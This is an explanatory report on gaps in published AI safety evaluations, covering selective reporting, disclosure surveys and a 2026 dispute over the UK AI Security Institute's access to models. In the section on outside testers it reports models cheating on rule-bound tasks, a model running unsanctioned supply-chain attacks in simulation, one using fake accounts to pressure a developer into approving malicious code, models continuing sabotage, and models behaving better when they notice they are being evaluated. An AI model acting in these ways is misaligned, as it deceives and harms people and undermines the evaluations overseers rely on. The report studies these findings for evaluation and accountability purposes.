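# Selective evaluation and missing results in AI safety reporting

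## What is a missing safety result, and how does it come to be missing?

Companies that build large AI models, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, test them for danger and publish some of what they find. A *safety evaluation* is a test of a model's dangerous capabilities, harmful tendencies or safeguards, with a recorded result. Regulators, customers and journalists use these results to compare models and to judge which developers are careful, but many results are missing. Sometimes nobody ran the test, sometimes a developer ran it and didn't publish the result, and sometimes an outside laboratory asked for access to the model and never got it.

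A test of dangerous capabilities measures whether a model could help someone do serious harm. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, is a set of multiple-choice virology questions with images. Human experts average 0.221 on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model scored 0.58.

Tests of harmful tendencies measure what a model does when it has the chance to misbehave. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour (roughly, acting against what its users and developers intended) as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested Astra's safeguards by attacking it with a fixed set of prompts that try to get round a model's training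 to refuse, and counted the share of these *jailbreaks* that failed.

Safety scores need to be read more carefully than ordinary benchmark scores. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that GPT-5 beats GPT-2 on coherence and knowledge but may still rank below it on safety, because GPT-2 is too weak to help anyone design a weapon. A developer has less reason to publish a high virology score than a high coding score.

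Most results reach the public in a *system card*, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Some developers call it a model card or a model report. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, one model under two names with different safeguards, runs past 200 pages. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) observes that people deciding whether to adopt a model commonly rely on these documents and run no tests of their own, partly because reading a reported number takes no computing power. Yet even the widely used cards differ in which results they contain.

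Testing by a model's developer is *first-party* evaluation, and testing by an outside body, such as the nonprofit evaluator METR or the British government's AI Security Institute, is *third-party* evaluation. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Mythos 5.1 in-house. METR assessed how well the model could automate AI research, but it worked mainly from its own earlier findings on other models and from material that Anthropic supplied (scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member). It ran a small number of tests itself, over ten business days. This kind of evidence is partly first-party and partly third-party, and the database behind *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) has a separate label, "collaborative", for work that the two sides share.

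### The coverage table

A *coverage table* has models in the rows and evaluations in the columns, and each cell either holds a result or is missing one. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Virology questions answered correctly | Software exploits completed | False statements under pressure | Jailbreaks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 41% | 30% | 12% | 96% |
| Model B | missing | missing | 9% | 98% |
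| Model C | 38% | 22% | missing | 91% |

Nine of the twelve cells hold a number, and Model B looks like the safest of the three models based on those nine. It makes fewer false statements than Model A and refuses more jailbreaks than the other two. But both of its missing results are in the columns for dangerous capabilities, so readers can't tell from the table whether Model B is the most capable of the three at virology.

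A *missing result* is a cell in a coverage table with no usable public result, whatever the reason. Treating it as a zero can badly distort a score. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) compares 35 models that screen text for attacks on AI systems across 44 datasets, and only one of the table's 1,540 cells has no score. That cell is for a model called WildGuard, in a group of four datasets. The group score is a harmonic mean (the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals), so a single zero makes the whole mean zero. WildGuard's group score is 0.8336 if the analyst leaves the empty cell out, but 0 if the analyst fills it with a zero.

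### The stages of loss

The virology cell for Model B is empty. To fill it, somebody has to plan the test, the tester has to get access to the model and run the test, and somebody has to keep the result and publish it in a form that allows comparison with Models A and C. A failure at any of these steps can leave the cell empty.

Model B's developer may never have put virology on its list, in which case the result is missing because nobody planned the test. This kind of gap is called *never run*. If every developer leaves the same harm off the list, the table has no column for it and readers see no gap. For example, in a small test reported in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) gave Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 75 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard English-language set, first in English and then in machine translation into Hindi, Swahili,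 Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 unsafe answers to the 375 translated requests. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large (p = 0.0013), though another small model graded the answers, and its mistakes in those languages could account for part of the difference. A developer with an English-only list would have recorded 0% unsafe answers. Short lists are the norm, since 170 of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed test only for risks that their makers had defined in advance.

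Next the tester needs the model, which the developer already has. An outside body that wants to report in time for the launch needs *pre-deployment access*, permission to test a model before its release. Without that permission, its result is *blocked*. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to the institute, the first time the company had bypassed the British testers. The cell for Mythos 5.1 is empty in a column for the institute's pre-release tests.

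A test also counts as *never run* if a tester has full access but does not run it. Anthropic did not run its older automated tests of AI research skill on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had already passed the best human scores on many of them. For models that do not advance the frontier, the company may also skip *uplift trials*, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, because it thinks the results would probably not change its risk assessment. OpenAI likewise dropped two older sets of tests for prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads) once recent models had reached the top of the scale. Both companies published their reasons, so readers know that these results are missing and can judge whether the reasons are good.

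Once a test has started, its result can still be lost. The run can crash, or the tester can find a fault in the set-up and discard the number. A table cell can also contain a score that leaves out some of the test items. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* scores models only on the items for which they returned a usable verdict, and 81 cells are based on fewer items than the dataset holds. In the worst case, 421 of 1,709 items are missing. Outsiders cannot tell a discarded result from a *withheld* one, which the tester has but does not publish.

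Organizations can be open about withholding information. Anthropic tracks indicators of how much AI speeds up its own research, but it redacted many of them as sensitive from the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report. In its contribution to the Mythos 5.1 card, METR mentions another source of information about the model that it cannot disclose.

A developer can also publish a result late, after the decisions it might have informed. OpenAI released Astra and its card on 3 September 2026. On 22 September it added Astra's scores on updated versions of some alignment tests. It also corrected the values for HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, which had been wrong for nineteen days because of a misconfiguration.

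Last, a reader has to be able to compare the number with others. Some results are too *anonymised or vague* for that. In its August report, Anthropic called two systems Model 1 and Model 2. It has no plans to release them, so an outsider cannot match them to any product. In the Mythos 5.1 card, it described the model's weaknesses as a researcher in general terms, without quoting specific examples.

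Other results come from a *different model version*. Anthropic took several of its biology scores from an earlier snapshot of Mythos 5.1 that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, because refusals would have lowered the scores. This is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but the scores do not strictly describe the model that customers use. Reuel and colleagues also found the same system listed as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" in different sources. A reader who does not match such names correctly will see gaps where results exist, or merge versions that differ.

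Results for the same version may still come from different test setups. Anthropic recently updated its software for the Virology Capabilities Test. On the old software, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. On the new software, they scored 0.55 and 0.59, so the order flipped. Anthropic considers the differences too small to matter, which seems right, but a reader who took Opus 5's score from an old card and Mythos 5's from a new one would find a tie.

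Jailbreak tests vary more, because developers choose different numbers of attempts, attack methods and judges of what counts as harmful. For example, if each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, a model withstands a single attempt 99% of the time but withstands all of a hundred attempts only 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) surveyed 373 studies and found no single safety protocol, covering several kinds of risk, that developers apply consistently across the leading models. Two system cards may therefore both report jailbreak scores that can't be compared.

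### Four causes

A reader who knows at what stage a result went missing may still not know why. If nobody ran a test, it may have been too expensive, or the developer may have preferred not to know the result.

A safety result can be missing because of *refused access*, when a developer turns an outside tester away. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that Anthropic declined to submit Mythos 5.1.

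*Cost* affects some columns far more than others. Gaikwad's experiment in six languages took about two hours on one consumer computer. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic assembled panels of specialists in biological and chemical defence, and commissioned an exercise in which five biologists with doctorates worked alongside experts in language models for 16 hours. Evaluators short of money would probably run automated question sets and skip exercises with human experts.

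The *developer's choice* covers a developer's decisions about its own tests and publications. These decisions can be innocent, as the dropped prompt-injection tests show. The choice becomes *selective reporting* when a developer publishes some results and not others for reasons related to what they show. Some omissions have less calculated motives. The developers whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed about the social impacts of their models often gave disclosure a low priority unless it helped customers adopt the product or satisfied a regulator.

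The fourth cause, *a government's request*, surfaced in September 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the White House had made the request because it wanted to ensure American systems were secure before partners received them. By 11 October the administration had reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). While such a request stands, a gap in the institute's column may reflect American policy and give little information about the model or the developer's willingness to have it tested. Someone who had read only Ruberry's headline on 9 September would have attributed the Mythos 5.1 gap to Anthropic alone, but the later news provided another possible explanation.

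A result can also be missing for more than one reason. When Anthropic skips an uplift trial because the trial would take a lot of effort and the answer seems predictable, the effort required and the company's own choice both contribute, and outsiders have only the company's account of how much each mattered.

Model B's virology cell could be empty because the developer ran out of money before it could pay for the test. It could also be empty because the developer ran the test, saw that the model answered 60% of the questions correctly, and left the number out of the system card. The reader sees the same empty cell in both cases. In the first case, the gap is no evidence either way about what Model B knows of virology, and a grant or a cheaper test would fill it. In the second, Model B is more dangerous on this measure than Models A and C, and a grant wouldn't help, because the developer already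 has the number. Statisticians classify missing data by whether its absence depends on the hidden value. Real gaps tend to have a pattern. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited 62 AI systems, found that missing data followed the divide between closed and open-weight models, and warned against treating it as random.

Researchers who work from public documents often cannot tell why a result is missing. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) covers eight domains. In four of them, including cybersecurity, no Indian developer in the survey had published a score on the benchmarks under review. The researchers could not establish whether the developers had run the tests and not published the results, had never run them, or had no model capable of the task. They recorded national coverage in those four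 domains as zero and described this as a finding about disclosure, not capability.

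## How much of the safety record is missing?

Outsiders have no full list of the safety tests developers run, so researchers count the results developers publish. They choose a set of models, look for published results on each, and report how many they found. The count depends heavily on which models and tests they include.

### Chinese developers' releases

China's leading developers have published safety results for very few of their models. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarizes a Reuters story and gives figures from a report by SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun.

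SemiAnalysis found a published safety result that it could match to a specific model for 31 of the 857 releases (3.6%). Only nine releases (1.1%) had such a result at or before launch, and the other 22 had one only afterward. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 releases. The remaining 13 presumably had some statement about safety but no result for the particular model.

The 857 models work out at about 95 for each of the nine companies in less than six years, so most of them can't be flagship models. Suppose a developer releases a model in six sizes and publishes safety results only for the largest. It has covered one release in six if each size counts as a release, but all of them if the whole family counts as one.

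Reuel and colleagues' survey of social impact reporting lists only 33 releases from the same nine companies (StepFun appears there as JieyueStar). The survey counts models from one family released together as a single release, stops about a year earlier, and favours well-known models, so the totals are not directly comparable. But coverage depends heavily on which releases are counted. If, say, 100 of the 857 releases were important and all 31 published results belonged to those, coverage of important models would be 31%, which is still low but much higher than the 3.6% for all releases.

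Minor releases are arguably still worth counting. A small model is less likely to help an expert build a weapon, but it can still give harmful answers, as Gaikwad's test of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in translation showed. The 3.6% figure is a reasonable estimate of the chance of finding a safety result for a randomly chosen Chinese model, but a poor measure of how much these companies disclose about their most capable systems.

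The figure also covers only published results. The companies could have tested some of the 813 models privately. Based on these numbers alone, the share of models that somebody tested could be anywhere from 3.6% to 100%.

### American and Chinese developers on one scale

A fair comparison has to apply the same rules to both countries. Comparing the 3.6% with the long system cards that OpenAI and Anthropic publish with their main models would be unfair, because American developers also release minor models, some with little documentation.

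Reuel and colleagues did this for 186 releases from around the world, though for a different set of tests. They read what each developer published at launch on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content (such as hate speech), unequal performance across groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the labour of the people who label data and moderate content. On each subject a release scored between 0 and 3:

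- 0 if the developer reported no evaluation;
- 1 for a vague mention, along the lines of "we check for bias";
- 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method;
- 3 for a result with enough detail about the method and context to make sense of it.

The two cost subjects were scored slightly more leniently. A developer could score 1 by giving technical details, such as chip type and running time, that let an outsider estimate the cost.

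American releases averaged 0.70 and Chinese releases 0.31. On sensitive content, which is probably the closest of the seven to ordinary safety testing, the averages were 1.15 and 0.65. The Chinese developers in this sample reported less, but the American average is also low, and reporting varies more between companies in the same country than between the two countries.

| Developer (releases) | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental costs | Privacy | Average of all seven |
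|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (8) | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.75 | 0.50 | 1.18 |
| Google (15) | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 1.13 | 1.17 |
| DeepSeek (5) | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| OpenAI (17) | 1.47 | 1.29 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic (9) | 1.22 | 1.33 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Z.ai (7) | 0.29 | 1.43 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| xAI (3) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

DeepSeek scores slightly higher than OpenAI and much higher than Anthropic. Anthropic's lower score is easier to reconcile with its 200-page system cards given that none of the seven subjects scored is a dangerous capability. Reuel and colleagues looked at reports that developers produced with outside testers such as METR and the AI Security Institute, but left them out of the scores because they mostly deal with subjects such as biosecurity. Anthropic's 0.51 therefore doesn't measure how well the company reports its virology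 tests, and a survey restricted to biological and cyber risks might well rank the companies differently.

Minor releases also lower the American scores. PaLM 2, Google's leading language model in 2023, got full marks on five of the seven subjects. Google's less prominent Flan-UL2 scored 1 on each of the two cost subjects and 0 on the other five. A SemiAnalysis-style count of every American release would include many models like Flan-UL2.

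### How many of the cells are empty

The 186 releases and seven subjects make a coverage table with 1,302 cells. Reuel and colleagues give average scores and not the number of empty cells, but the averages limit how many cells can hold a concrete result. Their quarterly figures, weighted by the number of releases, average about 0.55 per cell. A cell with a concrete result scores at least 2. If every point came from cells that scored exactly 2, then 0.55 ÷ 2, or about 28% of the cells, would hold a concrete result. Any other mix of scores would make the share smaller, so at least about 72% of the cells had no concrete result at launch.

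The same arithmetic works for single subjects. Company releases (the survey also includes releases from universities, nonprofits and government bodies) averaged 0.95 for sensitive content, the best-covered subject, so at least 52% of them had no concrete result on it. The same was true of at least 63% for bias, 85% for privacy and 94% for the labour behind the data. The true shares are probably higher, because some releases scored 3 and others received one point for a vague mention.

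These figures depend on the scoring. Individual researchers scored the reports, with spot checks by others, and nobody calculated how often two scorers would have agreed. They judged how fully a developer had reported an evaluation, not how good the evaluation was. If a developer had updated a document since launch, the researchers scored the latest version, so some cells counted as filled at launch may have been empty then.

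### Reporting over time

The average score has fallen since 2022. Grouping the quarterly figures by year gives this picture:

| Year | Releases | Environmental costs | Bias | Sensitive content | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 1.59 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 2025 (to September) | 47 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.42 |

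Most of the fall is in reporting on environmental costs. Reporting on bias dropped between 2023 and 2024, but on sensitive content it hardly changed until 2025. The quarterly average rebounded from 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025, one of the worst in the data, to 0.66 in the third. That last quarter had only 11 releases, so it's hard to say whether reporting really improved.

An average can fall because developers report less, or because new developers who never reported much join the sample. The number of releases more than quadrupled between 2022 and 2024, so the second explanation is plausible. Tracking each developer separately avoids this problem, and both Meta and Google reported less at launch than they used to. Meta got full marks on bias for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but its next four releases, from Llama 3 to Llama 4, scored 1, 0, 0 and 1. Google got five full marks for PaLM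 2 in May 2023, but only a single point for Gemini 2.0 in December 2024, which it earned with a vague mention of sensitive content.

Meta was an exception to this decline. It kept scoring 3 on environmental costs for nearly every release, including Llama 4, while the average for everyone else fell sharply.

Developers published some of the missing results later. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 without a report and published fairness results about a year and a half afterwards. Environmental figures for Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large appeared six to 18 months after release. About 13% of the developers' own results in the data came out after launch, and these tended to be more detailed than the ones in launch documents.

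### What outside evaluators fill in

Outside researchers cover some of what the developers leave out. Reuel and colleagues collected 183 later sources, of which 152 were entirely the work of third parties, and scored them on the same scale. The third-party evaluations averaged 2.62, against 0.72 for the developers' own reports. (The 0.72 is higher than the 0.55 at launch, probably because it includes the results that developers added later.)

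The two averages, 0.72 for developers and 2.62 for academic papers, don't seem to measure quite the same thing. The developers' average includes a zero for every subject that a launch report left out, but an academic paper on bias apparently does not get six zeros for ignoring the other six subjects. A developer that reports thoroughly on bias and privacy and on nothing else would score 3 twice and 0 five times, an average of 0.86. Two academic papers that cover the same two subjects equally thoroughly would average 3. The team's choice of sources also tends to raise the academic average, since it accepted only peer-reviewed papers from its main literature search, and reviewers tend to insist on a description of the method.

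Outsiders probably report in more detail when they report at all, but it is difficult to tell from these averages how much more. Reuel and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that adjusts for the developer, the country and the year, and found a large gap on six of the seven subjects. That model has the same problem if it used the same zeros.

Third parties also choose what to test, and they mostly choose famous models. GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3 attracted the most outside evaluations, followed by several versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Models built for languages with little training data got far less attention. Some subjects are also almost impossible to evaluate without the developer's help. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it for bias, but only the developer knows how many people it paid to label its data, or in which countries they worked. There were almost no third-party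 evaluations of the labour behind the data.

### What people in the industry said about the gaps

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people in September and October 2025 and asked them, among other things, why so much is missing. Five worked at for-profit companies, two at nonprofits, two at universities and one at a civil society organisation.

Several of the answers were about companies' image. A person who works on model design at an American company said bias gets reasonable consideration but isn't a priority, and that in the current political climate "it's something we downplay". An interviewee at a Canadian company said the environment had become a touchy subject, and that companies report nothing because they don't want to look bad. The first answer is better evidence because the speaker was describing a group they belong to. The second is a generalisation about companies, which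 may be right but could also be industry gossip.

Concern for image can also lead to more reporting. One of the academics pointed out that companies worry about toxic output because corporate managers already understand the risk of a scandal over it, whereas bias and unequal performance are less obvious to them. That fits the scores, which are highest for sensitive content. An interviewee at a startup gave a more innocent explanation, that sensitive content is easier to define and measure than the other subjects and more people have built tests for it.

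Other interviewees described practical obstacles. One said that good evaluations don't exist for most of these subjects and that designing new ones takes a lot of time. Another said there weren't enough researchers to do the work. A third, at a nonprofit that builds language models, said that the nonprofit rents its computers and that some providers won't disclose even the data centre's postcode. Without the location, the nonprofit can't work out the environmental impact of its electricity use.

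Reuel and colleagues conclude that the gaps have different causes. They think reliable methods are lacking for privacy and the labour behind the data. They attribute the gap in environmental costs to changed priorities, since developers used to report these costs and then stopped. This argument is good for a company that published a carbon estimate in 2022, because it can't easily claim in 2025 that nobody knows how to make one. It is weaker for a developer that has since moved to rented computers or joined the sample late.

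Ten interviews aren't enough to establish how common each motive is. The researchers found the interviewees through their own professional contacts, and not all of them worked for developers. The interviewees were also asked to react to trends the survey had already found, which encourages people to explain them after the fact. But it would be hard to tell from a system card that a company was downplaying something, so even a few such statements are useful.

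### Results that nobody else has checked

A reported result may come from only one organisation. The database behind *Evaluation Cards*, which an overlapping team published in June 2026, contains about 50,000 model-benchmark pairs with at least one reported result. Only one party has reported a result for 98.2% of these pairs, which leaves about 900 where a reader can compare figures from different parties.

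Repeating a test would be one way to check the rest, but 96.5% of the records in the database lack at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result. The result may still be correct, but if a second team gets a different number, it may not be able to tell whether the first team made a mistake or used different settings.

The 98.2% should not be added to the figures for empty cells, because the database includes only tests with published results. SemiAnalysis and Reuel and colleagues started from the models and looked for results, so they could find gaps. Working out how much of the record is both present and confirmed would require combining the two kinds of count, which cover different models and tests.

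### Results without names

Some published safety test results for Chinese models leave out the models' names. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, released its first AI safety evaluations in April 2024, according to *Abandoned?*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates and discusses Chinese writing on AI. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT's tests have identified high risks in Chinese models, but that most of the published results don't name the models.

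In July 2025 CAICT released evaluations of 15 models: two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family and four from the GLM family made by Zhipu (now called Z.ai). It rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low and nine as medium. The other two presumably received higher ratings. From these totals alone, a reader can work out that at least three of the nine Qwen models were medium risk, because only six of the 15 models were outside that group. But the reader can't tell whether DeepSeek's two models were the safest in the set, the most dangerous or somewhere in between.

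CAICT's published results can also be narrower than its tests. Its safety tests have included topics such as "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", which sound similar to what Western researchers call harmful tendencies. But ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* notes that the benchmark update for the first quarter of 2025 gave results only for hallucination, when a model makes things up. All 15 models in that round hallucinated more than 10% of the time. For the second quarter of 2026, CAICT tested AI agents. ChinAI's *Around the Horn (26th episode)* reports that the content the agents produced was generally under control, but that they showed high rates of harmful behaviour in other areas.

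Anonymity may help CAICT get companies to take part, because a company has less to fear from a bad result that nobody can trace to it. CAICT is recruiting companies for the 2026 evaluations through an industry body, the AI Industry Alliance. Anonymous results are better than no test at all. They can show a regulator or researcher that a problem is widespread, as the hallucination figures did, but they don't help a customer choose between Qwen and DeepSeek.

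A count like SemiAnalysis's is weak evidence about the testing itself, because SemiAnalysis counted a result only if it could match it to a specific model. If CAICT tested a model and published the result without naming the model, that model could still be among the 813 with no disclosure, alongside models that nobody has tested. CAICT would know the model's score, which could be excellent or alarming.

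## What is lost when outside evaluators are refused or limited access?

The British government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, and for years developers have voluntarily given it access to leading models before deployment. In September 2026 this arrangement partly broke down. AISI's publications from before and after give some idea of what the public loses when an outside tester gets a model late or not at all.

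### What AISI's tests add

AISI can give models from rival developers the same test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports one such comparison, in which models had to find hidden strings inside simulated computer systems. Each task had clear rules, and AISI counted how often a model broke them or took a shortcut.

| Model | Developer | Test runs with cheating |
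|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

The figure for GPT-5.4 comes from 67 of 475 runs. If the other models had about as many runs, chance would rarely produce a gap as large as that between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview, but it could easily produce the gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A reader would struggle to build this table from system cards, because each developer chooses its own tasks and its own definition of cheating.

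Outside tests can also give a less flattering picture than the developer's own. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test that the institute ran before OpenAI released Astra. AISI gave Astra a cybersecurity exercise and watched whether it would attack targets outside the exercise, for example by tampering with software that other people rely on. Language models simulated the whole environment, so nobody was harmed. AISI also turned off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block such activity, to see what it would attempt without them. Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

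In OpenAI's own simulation on Codex tasks, by contrast, Astra had behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The two results are compatible, because the simulation covered everyday coding work, while the other result came from hacking exercises with the filters off. But a customer who had seen only the Codex figure would have concluded that Astra was the better behaved model overall.

An outside evaluator may also interpret the same evidence differently. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Mythos 5 used fake accounts during an AISI evaluation to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, and both saw better behaviour from newer models. They disagreed about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness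 that they were being evaluated, and without AISI, readers would have had only Anthropic's view. If the models behaved better because they knew they were being evaluated, their better scores are weak evidence of how they behave in ordinary use.

### The dispute of September and October 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, for approved partners only. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) relayed a Financial Times story which reported that the company had declined to submit the model to AISI but had given access to similar American organisations. Mythos 5.1 has relaxed safeguards, so its dangerous capabilities matter more than those of a model that refuses most harmful requests.

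Anthropic gave little explanation. Jones quotes the launch announcement, in which the company said the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to expand access to domestic and international partners. This explains why British companies had to wait, but it is less clear why AISI, a government testing body, also had to, since it had tested Anthropic's earlier models before release. The Cabinet Office replied only that AISI continued to work closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic.

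The American government had been controlling access to these models for months. In June it imposed temporary export restrictions on Mythos 5 and its sister model Fable 5, which shut out foreign users. According to Jones, the Commerce Department worried that people could bypass the models' safeguards. By July, Constantin (2026) was reporting in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the administration dictated which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic may therefore have had little freedom to share Mythos 5.1 with a foreign government, even if it wanted to.

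AISI did test Astra, which OpenAI released two days after Mythos 5.1. OpenAI rates Astra's cybersecurity capability as "critical", so harmlessness can't explain why AISI tested it and not Mythos 5.1. OpenAI may have shared its model earlier, or the US government may have treated the two companies differently, but no public information establishes the reason.

On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. A senior American official said the same policy had applied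 to "every new frontier model that comes out". Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to the models launched on 22 September and counted it as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The evidence for Mythos 5.1 is stronger because AISI's director acknowledged that the institute had no access to it, whereas the account of the September launches relies mostly on Politico's unnamed sources.

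The White House backed down within three weeks, and on 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI would keep its early access. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Narayan had lobbied for the reversal and was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models. But when Bloomberg asked whether the deal would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

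That caution seems justified, because the reversal lets American developers share their models with AISI but doesn't require them to.

### Which results the public lacks

The clearest loss is a set of AISI results for Mythos 5.1 at its release. AISI had published several results for Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the same family, and these indicate roughly what the missing results would have covered.

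AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model did significantly better than earlier models on simulated multi-step attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company network.

AISI also tested whether models would continue an act of sabotage that was already under way. Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6, 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. AISI warned that its methods were still in development and that models increasingly notice when they are being tested, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Still, the most capable of the four models had the worst score, and a company about to adopt Mythos 5.1 would have wanted to know whether the rate had risen or fallen since.

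The public also lost a comparison between Mythos 5.1 and Astra, two of the most capable models in the world, which came out in the same week. AISI's later work covers Astra but not Mythos 5.1. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) presents results on AISI's hardest simulated network, which has stronger defences than The Last Ones and no way in planted by AISI. Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. All three are OpenAI models, but AISI expects to test other developers' models in future.

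There isn't enough evidence to blame the September dispute for that gap. The White House had withdrawn its request seven weeks earlier, and AISI may have started with the models it already had. The results don't show that OpenAI's models are more dangerous at hacking than Anthropic's, because an Anthropic model might have done just as well. But a reader who sees two OpenAI models defeat Zero Energy, and no Anthropic model, could easily conclude that they are.

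AISI may later have obtained some of the results it had missed. The disagreement over why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 suggests that it had results on some later Anthropic models by late October. By then, Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos 5.1 for weeks. Late results are useful for comparing models, but they can't help anyone decide whether a model is ready for release.

Outsiders did test Mythos 5.1. American organisations had access, and METR contributed an assessment to the system card. But the public may learn little from the American government's share of that work. Ruberry reported growing concern about the secrecy of the Trump administration's framework for AI security, which the administration has declined to publish. If US officials publish nothing, the cell in the public coverage table stays empty, even if their testing is as thorough as AISI's would have been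 and they learn everything AISI would have learned.

### A developer's refusal and a government's rule

A developer that decides model by model whether to allow outside testing can withhold the models it expects to do badly. Suppose a company has five models that would score 10%, 12%, 14%, 16% and 48% on an outside test of dangerous capabilities, an average of 20%. If the company submits only the first four, the published average is 13%, which makes the company look safer than it is.

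If a government withholds the scores of all five models under a uniform rule, outsiders lose more information than if it withholds only one. But no misleading average appears, and the missing score gives readers no reason to suspect a problem with the fifth model in particular. Whether analysts can safely ignore such gaps depends on how uniform the rule really is.

The US may not have applied its rule uniformly. The official said it applied to every new frontier model, yet AISI tested Astra before release. Both can be true because the rule concerned the order of testing, and US officials may have finished with Astra before AISI began. Outsiders can't check this without knowing when each American review started and ended.

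Even a rule that covers every model can produce gaps that depend on the results. The White House's stated aim was to secure American systems first, and a model that finds many weaknesses in those systems would presumably take longer to clear than one that finds few. AISI would then wait longest for access to the models that are best at hacking, and the most worrying results would appear last.

The White House also made a request, and companies can have their own reasons for agreeing to one. A developer with an embarrassing model might welcome an official excuse to skip a test, though there is no sign that Anthropic or OpenAI thought this way. A government request fully explains a skipped test only if the developer would otherwise have handed over the model.

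### Partial access

Most outside evaluators get partial access. Levels of access are commonly described by how much of the system's internals the evaluator can inspect.

| Level | What the evaluator can do | What remains hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read the answers, as a customer does | Whether a failure reflects a lack of ability or a safeguard |
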